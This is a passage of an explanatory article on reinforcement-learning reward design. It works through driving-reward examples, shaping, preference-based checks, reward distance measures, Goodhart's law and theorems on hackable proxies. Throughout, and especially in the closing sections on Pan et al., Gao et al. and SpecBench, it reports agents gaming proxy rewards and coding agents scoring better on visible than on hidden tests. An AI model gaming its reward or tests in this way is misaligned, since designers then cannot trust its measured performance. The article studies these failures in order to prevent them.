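The same objection does not apply to a penalty for fuel use, because people do want to save fuel. A car could save petrol by failing to accelerate out of danger, but if the penalty has the right weight, the saving is far too small to justify a collision. Nobody wants a car in the middle of its lane for its own sake, however, so giving up safety to stay there gains nothing of value.

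### When shaping is harmless

The potential-based shaping mentioned with the boat race leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ(s) is the potential, the fixed number attached to situation s, the shaped reward for moving from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the bonuses over a trajectory, each situation's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

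total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such tasks potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of all behaviour if and only if the starting situations are the same. Any other added term will change the best policy in at least one task.

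A car journey ends, so the first term matters. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the potential is minus the number of kilometres left on a 10 km trip. A car that crashes halfway then keeps a bonus of 5, while a parked car has earned 0, so the shaping has made crashing more attractive. Giving every ending the same potential, say 0, fixes this, because the total bonus is then 10 whether the car arrives, crashes or sits still until time runs out. The bonus no longer affects the comparison between these outcomes, even though the crashed car receives 5 of it at the moment of impact, which looks absurd.

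None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed any guarantee of this kind. Only two acknowledged that they were using shaping.

### A crash or a parked car

The second check uses people's comparisons to test a reward rather than to build one. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, it should have the higher return.

Knox and colleagues compared two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash had the higher return in seven of the nine.

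One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point for every metre of progress and, according to Knox and colleagues, subtracted only 0.00002 points for the greatest possible collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashed halfway scored 501 points and a car that stayed parked scored 0. Another reward penalised the car for every moment it was not at the desired speed. A parked car lost about 3,711 points before time ran out, while a car that crashed halfway gained 175.

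These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and on the assumption that the car drives faultlessly until it crashes. Knox and colleagues expect the overall result to hold under other assumptions, which seems likely when the gaps are this large. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

The check also works on averages. Suppose a reward is proportional to the distance covered. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second taxi, as most commuters presumably would.

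### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can pass this check and still lead to reckless driving, because the check only requires that a trip guaranteed to end in a crash score worse than staying parked. Real trips carry only a small risk of a crash. The third check is to find the crash risk at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average.

Suppose a 10 km trip pays 1 per kilometre and a crash costs C. A successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0, and a crash halfway 5 − C. If C is 3, the crash returns 2, so even a certain crash beats staying parked. If C is 50, the crash returns −45. Write p for the probability of success at the break-even point, which is called the indifference point:

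G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

0 = 10p − 45(1 − p), so p = 45/55, or about 0.82.

At the break-even point, the car completes p/(1 − p) = 4.5 trips for every crash. Including the half trip before the crash, it drives 5 trips, or 50 km, per crash. Driving is therefore still worthwhile for a car that crashes slightly less than once every 50 km, even though a penalty of 50 sounds severe next to a reward of 10 for a whole trip.

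The general result is simple:

km per crash = ((C − 5)/10 + ½) × 10 = C.

If a car receives a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of C per crash, the reward for driving C kilometres exactly offsets one crash. A designer who wants no more than one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of one million.

A penalty for standing still weakens this standard. If the parked car loses 20 before time runs out, the crash penalty of 50 makes driving worthwhile at one crash per 13 km. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives the example of a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the penalty for waiting is large enough, driving into the obstacle earns more reward than waiting.

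Two of the nine driving rewards passed the second check. One was for crossing junctions. It gave 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time ran out, and −10.1 for a crash. This puts p at about 0.83, so a car that crashed on almost one crossing in six, or once every 110 metres, would score as well as one that waited. The other was for driving through crowds, and its break-even rate was one crash per 1.02 km.

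Knox and colleagues compared these rates with those of American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, because Knox and colleagues took the age group's rate of police-reported crashes and multiplied it by 37 to account for alcohol. But even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, all nine rewards would still allow a car to crash far more often than a drunk teenager.

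A designer also has to decide what rate of deaths is acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, which removes the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth 1 dollar, driving is worthwhile at that valuation with up to one death per 11.6 million km. A designer who finds this rate too high can raise the value placed on a life or set a separate limit on deaths.

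### Whether a large penalty stops the car from driving

An obvious objection to a penalty of a million is that no agent could learn from it. A beginner that crashes every 2 km would earn 2 and lose a million each time. It would correctly learn not to drive, and so would never improve. Many designers presumably choose small penalties for this reason.

Knox and colleagues reply that this objection confuses the task with the method of learning it. Whether a given penalty is too large depends on the agent's current driving skill, which has no bearing on how bad a crash is. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or temporarily using a smaller penalty as a form of shaping. In the second approach, the designer sets the true penalty at a million, trains with a much smaller one, and raises it to the true value as the driving improves. Because the shaping is gone by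 the end of training, it does not change which policy is best.

The distinction seems right, and it gives the designer a true reward for judging the finished car. But Knox and colleagues didn't test either suggestion, and they list a demonstration as future work. A lenient start also means many crashes early on, so it should be done in a simulator. Setting the right penalty probably wouldn't always be enough, since the Pong agents described earlier kept returning to the forbidden zone despite a penalty larger than anything they could earn.

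### Searching for loopholes

The fourth check needs a trained agent, so a designer has to run it on a trial version of the agent. When the agent behaves badly, the designer calculates the return of that run, then edits the run as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and calculates the return again. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

Suppose a reward function gives a car reward for every metre it moves closer to its destination but no penalty for moving away. The car circles a roundabout, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brings it closer. If the designer removes the extra laps, the car's total reward falls, so the reward function is at fault. If the total had risen instead, it would be more likely that the agent had not finished learning. Rewards for speed alone have a similar weakness, because a car can collect them while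 driving away from its destination, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out.

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the researchers had already removed such loopholes, since all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error. Small loopholes are harder to notice because the car still mostly does its job, as the racing agent did when it stayed too close to the middle of the track.

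### Warning signs

If a reward lacks a term, the agent is indifferent to whatever that term would have measured. A reward for progress with no term for comfort may teach a car to brake and accelerate violently, and Abouelazm and colleagues found that several published rewards left out comfort. Redundant terms count the same thing more than once. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair bills, it penalises damage to the car twice, and the designer can't tell from either penalty alone how heavily a dented door counts. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* addresses both problems before the designer sets any weights.

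The framework, proposed in 2026, starts with a list of the task's objectives, derives measurable results from them, and uses a small set of those results as reward terms. Their weights are fitted to people's preferences only after the terms are chosen.

Omitting a detail such as the length of a time step can matter as much as omitting a term from the reward. Suppose a car loses 0.1 points per time step and 10 points for a crash. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the crash penalty equals the penalty for 10 seconds of delay. If someone reruns the experiment with steps half as long, it equals the penalty for only 5 seconds, although the written reward function is the same. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions for ending an episode.

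### Counting agreements

A designer who has collected a longer list of people's preferences can count how many of them the reward reproduces. Muslimani and colleagues turn this count into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts those that tie only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It can be computed without a true reward, and potential-based shaping doesn't affect it as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situations.

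In their example, a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash, which returns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The gamble therefore gets a higher reward than staying parked, though most people would rank it lower. The reward ordering matches most people's ranking on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

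The only disagreement in this example is the one that matters for safety, but the coefficient weights every pair equally. If the designer added 94 easy pairs on which everyone agreed, the score would rise to 0.98 and the reward would be just as dangerous. The list of disagreements is therefore worth reading as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, using a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water and spend as little time as possible hungry. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents in 65 percent of cases with the reward functions alone, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. They also found the work less demanding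 with the coefficient. They seemed to be faster, but the difference was not statistically significant and the timings excluded the time needed to produce a ranking.

The "expert" was the task's own performance measure, which the researchers also used to decide which agents were better. The experiment shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but it can't show how well the method works when the ranking comes from someone who has overlooked something.

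### From choosing a reward to learning one

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with a harder task and a human expert. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The expert, one of the researchers, had judged 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone could see the return their current weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

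That is a large difference for one extra number to make, especially since the control group could have counted the agreements themselves. It is also very uncertain because the groups were so small, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. The task's default reward produced a success rate of 100 percent. Participants with the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

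The researchers therefore also tried to make a program find the reward with the highest score. A count of agreements jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives a training algorithm no direction to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α(R(A) − R(B))).

Here y is 1 if the person preferred clip A and −1 if they preferred B. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes it closer to a plain count of right and wrong pairs. It is nearly flat at both ends, so a pair that the reward model gets badly wrong has little further effect on training, whereas under the standard loss described earlier it would keep changing the model.

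Ignoring badly wrong pairs is useful if they are wrong clicks. But the program might be unable to distinguish a rare but correct judgement about a hazard from a mistake, and so ignore both.

In the landing task, Soft-TAC had a success rate of 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for the standard loss, though the difference was not significant. On two simulated robotics tasks, it did about as well as the standard loss or somewhat better, but much worse than training on the true reward. The clearest gains came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where agents trained with Soft-TAC to drive fast averaged a best lap of 271 seconds, compared with 278 for the standard loss and 276 for the default reward.

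The researchers also fitted a reward to preferences for aggressive driving, and the program reduced the collision penalty almost to zero. This matched the preferences, which included hitting other cars. A high score means that a reward matches what somebody asked for.

### The distance between two rewards

A designer may want to compare two rewards, such as a learned reward and the true reward of a benchmark. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they lead to the same behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values but not the resulting behaviour, and that a very small reward and its negative have almost the same values but lead to opposite behaviour.

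Gleave and colleagues deal with this in a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two steps. The first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S, S′ and A are situations and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If someone raises the potential of s′, the first term goes up by γ times that amount and the second average goes down by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. A change to the potential of s cancels in the same way. The last average removes any constant added to every reward.

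The second step takes a large sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. A correlation of 0.98 between them, measured after removing the effect of shaping, gives a distance of 0.1.

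Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, which here means the return lost by training perfectly on the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K measures how well the sample covers what the trained agents will do. If a move makes up one in a million of the sample but the trained agent has a 50 percent chance of making it at some step, K is at least 500,000. With γ at 0.99, a typical reward of 1 and a distance of 0.01, the limit on the loss is 16 if K is 1 and 8 million if K is 500,000. The second limit is useless, because if no single reward is larger than 1, no policy can lose more than 200. Crashes are rare in most samples, so the guarantee is weakest for an agent that has learned to crash.

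### Disputes about EPIC

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC gives no guarantee about worst-case regret under what they consider the right definition of regret. For example, the proof by Gleave and colleagues covers only perfectly trained agents, and real training usually stops short of that. Skalse and colleagues propose a family of measures called STARC, which also removes shaping and scale before comparing rewards but accounts for how the environment responds to actions. They prove that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and in their experiments these distances tracked it more closely than EPIC did.

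The drawback is that a designer has to know the environment. Gleave and colleagues deliberately designed EPIC without this requirement so that their result would still apply if the agent later worked somewhere else. But EPIC's random pairs therefore include moves that could never happen, such as a car jumping from one side of town to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward model gives these moves inaccurate values because it was not trained on anything like them. Calculating EPIC exactly also requires every possible move, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers feasible only in small environments, so larger ones need approximations based on samples.

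The larger obstacle is that a true reward to compare with seldom exists outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a result is more likely to be right if several methods reach it. This would help expose a model that had gone wrong by chance, but not the error in the robot example, where the judges couldn't see how hard the robot gripped, because every model fitted to their judgements would share that error.

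### Trajectories that nobody compared

These comparisons reveal a flaw only if someone chooses trajectories that expose it. With a penalty of a million, the reward in the worked example passes the tests with the parked car and the crash. But if it counts only the car's own collisions, a trip that forces a cyclist off the road gets the same reward as a safe one, and the designer won't discover this unless they think to test that case.

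Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow set of trajectories can hide a bad reward, and recommend collecting varied trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. That is encouraging for a world with 16 squares, but a road has far more kinds of situation. Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, and they consider it impractical to look for unintended incentives by hand in such a complex task. They suggest starting with programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic scenarios. Such a program could well produce the case with the cyclist, but a person would still have to judge which of the resulting trips was better.

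Learned rewards are harder to check because nobody can inspect a neural network's weights for a shaping term, a missing attribute or a double penalty. The designer can still feed trajectories to the network and compare the returns, which Knox and colleagues recommend as a partial test. This test requires recordings or simulations of crashes, and if the training data contained few crashes, the value the network assigns to a crash is largely a guess.

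Indifference points can be misleading when a reward is learned from clips of equal length, because comparing such clips does not fix the reward's zero point. In the worked example with a penalty of 50, suppose that a full trip and a period of parking each last 10 minutes and that the crash comes after five. A model could fit the same comparisons with 5 subtracted from the reward for every minute. The parked car and the successful trip would then each lose 50, while the crash would lose only 25 because it ends the episode early. The break-even rate would change from one crash per 50 km to one per 25 km. The designer therefore has to collect some comparisons between trajectories of different lengths, or fix the zero point by hand, before calculating a crash rate from the model.

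## Why a reward that passes inspection fails under optimisation

A person who checks a reward looks at a limited number of trajectories, most of which show ordinary behaviour. Training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. If the reward gives a rare behaviour far too high a score, the person will probably never see the error, but training may well find that behaviour and make it common.

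*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a text generator with three possible outputs. Before training, it produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the third 2 percent of the time. The outputs' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60 percent weight to true quality and 40 percent to the score for an irrelevant feature. If we invent feature scores of 0 for the first two outputs and 1 for the third, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward.

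A designer who reads 20 outputs has a 67 percent chance of missing the worst one. Before training, the correlation between reward and quality across all the generator's outputs is 0.82, which would reassure most people. Training then multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ makes training favour high-reward outputs more strongly.

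| λ | Average reward | Share of the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.45 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 86% | 0.47 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces the second output with the first, but harder training replaces the first with the third. The reward function is the same in every row, so it looked equally good to anyone who inspected it before training.

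### Goodhart's law

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people put pressure on it to control something (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In reinforcement learning, the regularity is the match between the proxy reward and the intended objective in the behaviour people have inspected, and training applies the pressure.

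*Embedded Agency* describes four ways this can happen, following a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy is the intended objective plus random error, so the policy with the highest score is partly lucky.
- Extremal: the proxy works over the ordinary range and fails outside it. A bigger gap to the car in front is safer up to a point, but a car that leaves a gap of a kilometre is an obstruction.
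- Causal: the proxy goes along with the objective but does not produce it. Careful owners may wash their cars more often, but washing a car does not make it safer to drive.
- Adversarial: the agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Regressional error alone is fairly harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. The expected true gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

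Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a policy that scores 4 above average has a true reward only about 2 above average, but a higher score still means a higher expected true reward.

This changes if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a thicker tail than the goal, meaning that extreme values are more common, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Nearly all of the very highest scores result from huge errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that the tail of the error also matters when training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. If the errors are thin-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the policy arbitrarily good, but if they are thick-tailed,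 some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting point. The reward models they measured seemed to have thin tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

### Leaving something out

The text generator's reward included something irrelevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that omitting something relevant from a reward can do unlimited damage.

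Suppose a delivery robot can spend up to 10 hours a day on deliveries (x hours) and brake maintenance (y hours). The intended objective is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either activity is worth less than the one before. The proxy reward counts only x. The robot starts with one hour of each and is idle for the other eight.

| Deliveries, x | Brakes, y | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
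| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

While there are idle hours to use, the proxy and the true value rise together, and anyone checking on the robot would conclude that the reward works. After that, the robot can deliver more only by neglecting its brakes. The best split is five hours each, which has a true value of 3.22 but a proxy reward of only 5. At (9, 1), with nine hours of deliveries and one of maintenance, another minute of deliveries adds only a ninth as much true value as the minute of maintenance it replaces, but the proxy rewards only deliveries. Over the last 10 percent of proxy reward, the true value loses all its earlier gains and falls without limit as y approaches zero.

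Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a world with any number of attributes that a person cares about, and a proxy that depends on only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is always better for the person, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that the robot eventually pushes the proxy to its maximum. Their theorem covers worlds where changing things too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or very bad. In such a world, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. They also prove that some incomplete proxies avoid this outcome in other worlds.

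A world often meets the condition because of diminishing returns. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimising a proxy made from any two of these raises total utility at first, then lowers it below its starting level.

The result depends heavily on the requirement that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the law required at least half an hour of brake maintenance a day, the delivery robot would end up at (9.5, 0.5), with a true value of 1.56, which is below its peak but still above its starting point. An omission is therefore much less dangerous when something outside the reward protects what the designer forgot. The result also describes a robot that optimises forever, whereas real training stops.

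A proxy can also fail when it leaves nothing out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose value function rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Given what is physically possible, the function is highest when the number of meals is at its maximum and customer satisfaction is zero.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a reward for a useful intermediate step can be just as harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gets a reward of 100 for each delivery, which takes 1,000 steps, and 1 for each step it spends refuelling, because refuelling helps it deliver. Delivering averages 0.1 per step and refuelling gives 1, so the car gets the most reward by refuelling forever. This is easy to miss on inspection because 1 looks negligible next to 100.

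### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an increase in proxy reward can never reduce the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A search that moves from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

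In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom seems safe, because if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true value.

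But that proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomise its actions. Always cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90 percent of the time has a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9.

More generally, the paper's main theorem shows that if all random policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. The argument is simplest when a policy can choose at random between other policies at the start of a run. An unhackable proxy must share a best policy and a worst policy with the true reward. Mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale from 0 (always the worst) to 1 (always the best), and each reward places every other policy somewhere on that scale. Suppose a policy is at 0.6 under the proxy and 0.4 under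 the true reward. An even mixture of best and worst is at 0.5 under both, so the proxy ranks the policy above the mixture and the true reward ranks it below. The proxy is therefore hackable unless every policy has the same position under both rewards.

The theorem also applies to policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, so looking only at those does not help. But a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies.

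Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that designers should check the resulting policy before using it. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is a weak reason for alarm, because a proxy counts as hackable even if its only disagreement with the true reward is tiny or concerns a policy that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict.

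*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a different threshold. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing policy, such as typical human driving, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the existing one. In the text generator example, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the reward and lowers the quality, which is enough to make the reward hackable. But the quality is still higher than before training, so under this definition hacking starts only with more pressure, such as a λ of 0.02. The definition suits a designer deciding whether to replace an existing system, but it would not flag a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak and is still above the existing policy's.

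### What the data cannot settle

A learned reward can still have these problems, because the data often doesn't identify the true reward exactly. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions often fit people's demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. They work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with each kind of data, and whether it matters for how the designer wants to use the reward.

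Suppose a driver always stops at red lights, and each stop carries a penalty of 5 for lost time. A penalty of 10 for running a light would explain this behaviour, and so would a penalty of 10,000. With either one, the car would drive the same way on the dry roads where the driver gave the demonstrations. On an icy road, braking might carry a 1 percent chance of a skid with a penalty of 2,000, which raises the expected penalty for stopping by 20, to 25. The car with the smaller penalty for running a light would now drive through it, while the other would still brake. The designer could not have learned which reward was right from any number of demonstrations on dry roads.

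Even when the data do favour one reward, a small error on them says little about regret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that is small on tested examples from an error with a limit that holds for every policy. Write Ĵ for the expected return under the learned reward and J for the true one. If they differ by at most ε for every policy, then the best policy π* and the policy π̂ that maximises Ĵ satisfy

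J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε,

so training on the learned reward loses at most 2ε.

A test on recorded trips provides no such limit. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 9,999 trips and 100 too high on one, in which the car took a short cut along the pavement. Its average error is 0.01. If the true reward is 30 for a good trip and −60 for the short cut, the model gives the short cut 40, so training produces a car that always drives along the pavement, with a regret of 90. If the error had been at most 0.01 for every policy, the regret could not have exceeded 0.02.

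Researchers call this gap error-regret mismatch. The coverage factor in the EPIC bound, discussed earlier, measures the same weakness, because it grows when the trained agent does things that are rare in the sample.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These results show what could happen, but a designer also needs to know how likely it is. A proxy may be hackable only through behaviour so strange that it would never arise in training. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* acknowledges that its model gives no probability of catastrophe, since estimating one would require assumptions about which proxies are likely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes that, with some care, designers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

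Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe most known cases of reward hacking as benign and agree that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

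The objection seems right about any single theorem, and it is a good reason not to treat "hackable" as meaning "dangerous". It is less convincing as a reason not to worry, because the policies that training finds need not be typical. The 2 percent output in the first example was rare until training made it the usual output. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens in practice.

### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

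In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) hand-wrote nine plausible but faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. The largest neural networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

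| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Cost to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
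| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small agents slow the traffic slightly and merge. Above a certain size, agents stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 27, the average is 27. If it stays where it is, the average is 28.5, so the proxy is higher even though that car never completes its journey.

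A designer who had tested this proxy with a small agent would have seen good driving, and the trend would have given little warning of the change. Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts phase transitions. Factors other than size also mattered. In Riverraid, more training first raised and then lowered the true reward under the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

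They also checked whether the failing proxies were obviously bad. Most correlated clearly and positively with the true reward over 30 runs, both early in training and at the end. Only the speed proxy in the merging task correlated negatively. The most highly correlated proxies did not lead to reward hacking, so checking the correlation is useful, but a designer can't rely on a positive correlation to rule out reward hacking.

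Two of the five failures are debatable, though the traffic failures are more convincing. The large epidemic agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because acting before people can see an outbreak may be unpopular. The large insulin agent reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and it counts as a failure because it cost more. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 0.32 dollars, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would disagree with the "true" reward for insulin.

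The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they describe did poorly on at least one of the five tasks.

These agents learned from scratch and had no knowledge of what the designer wanted. More capable systems may now be better at inferring what the designer intended. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest still had one. Greater capability therefore doesn't always make reward hacking worse, at least when the agent has a written specification as well as a score to raise.

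### Over-optimising a reward model

Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies by hand, whereas Gao and colleagues studied proxies that were reward models fitted to comparisons. Having people judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. This model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. The researchers fitted proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to most of these labels. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

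They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and used its square root, d. The gold score, counted from its starting value, followed two simple formulas:

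best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would disappear completely only at about 200 billion answers, so best-of-n is hard to overdo by accident. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy and can move it much further from its starting point.

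Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They suggest that α reflects regressional error and that β mostly reflects extremal error, which occurs when the policy produces answers unlike those in the training data.

Larger reward models and more data both reduced over-optimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but over-optimised by about the same amount, unlike the pattern in Pan and colleagues' agents, but the experiments covered only these two sizes. They also leave out human errors of judgement, such as believing that the robot hand had grasped its object when it only appeared to, because the gold model defines the truth.

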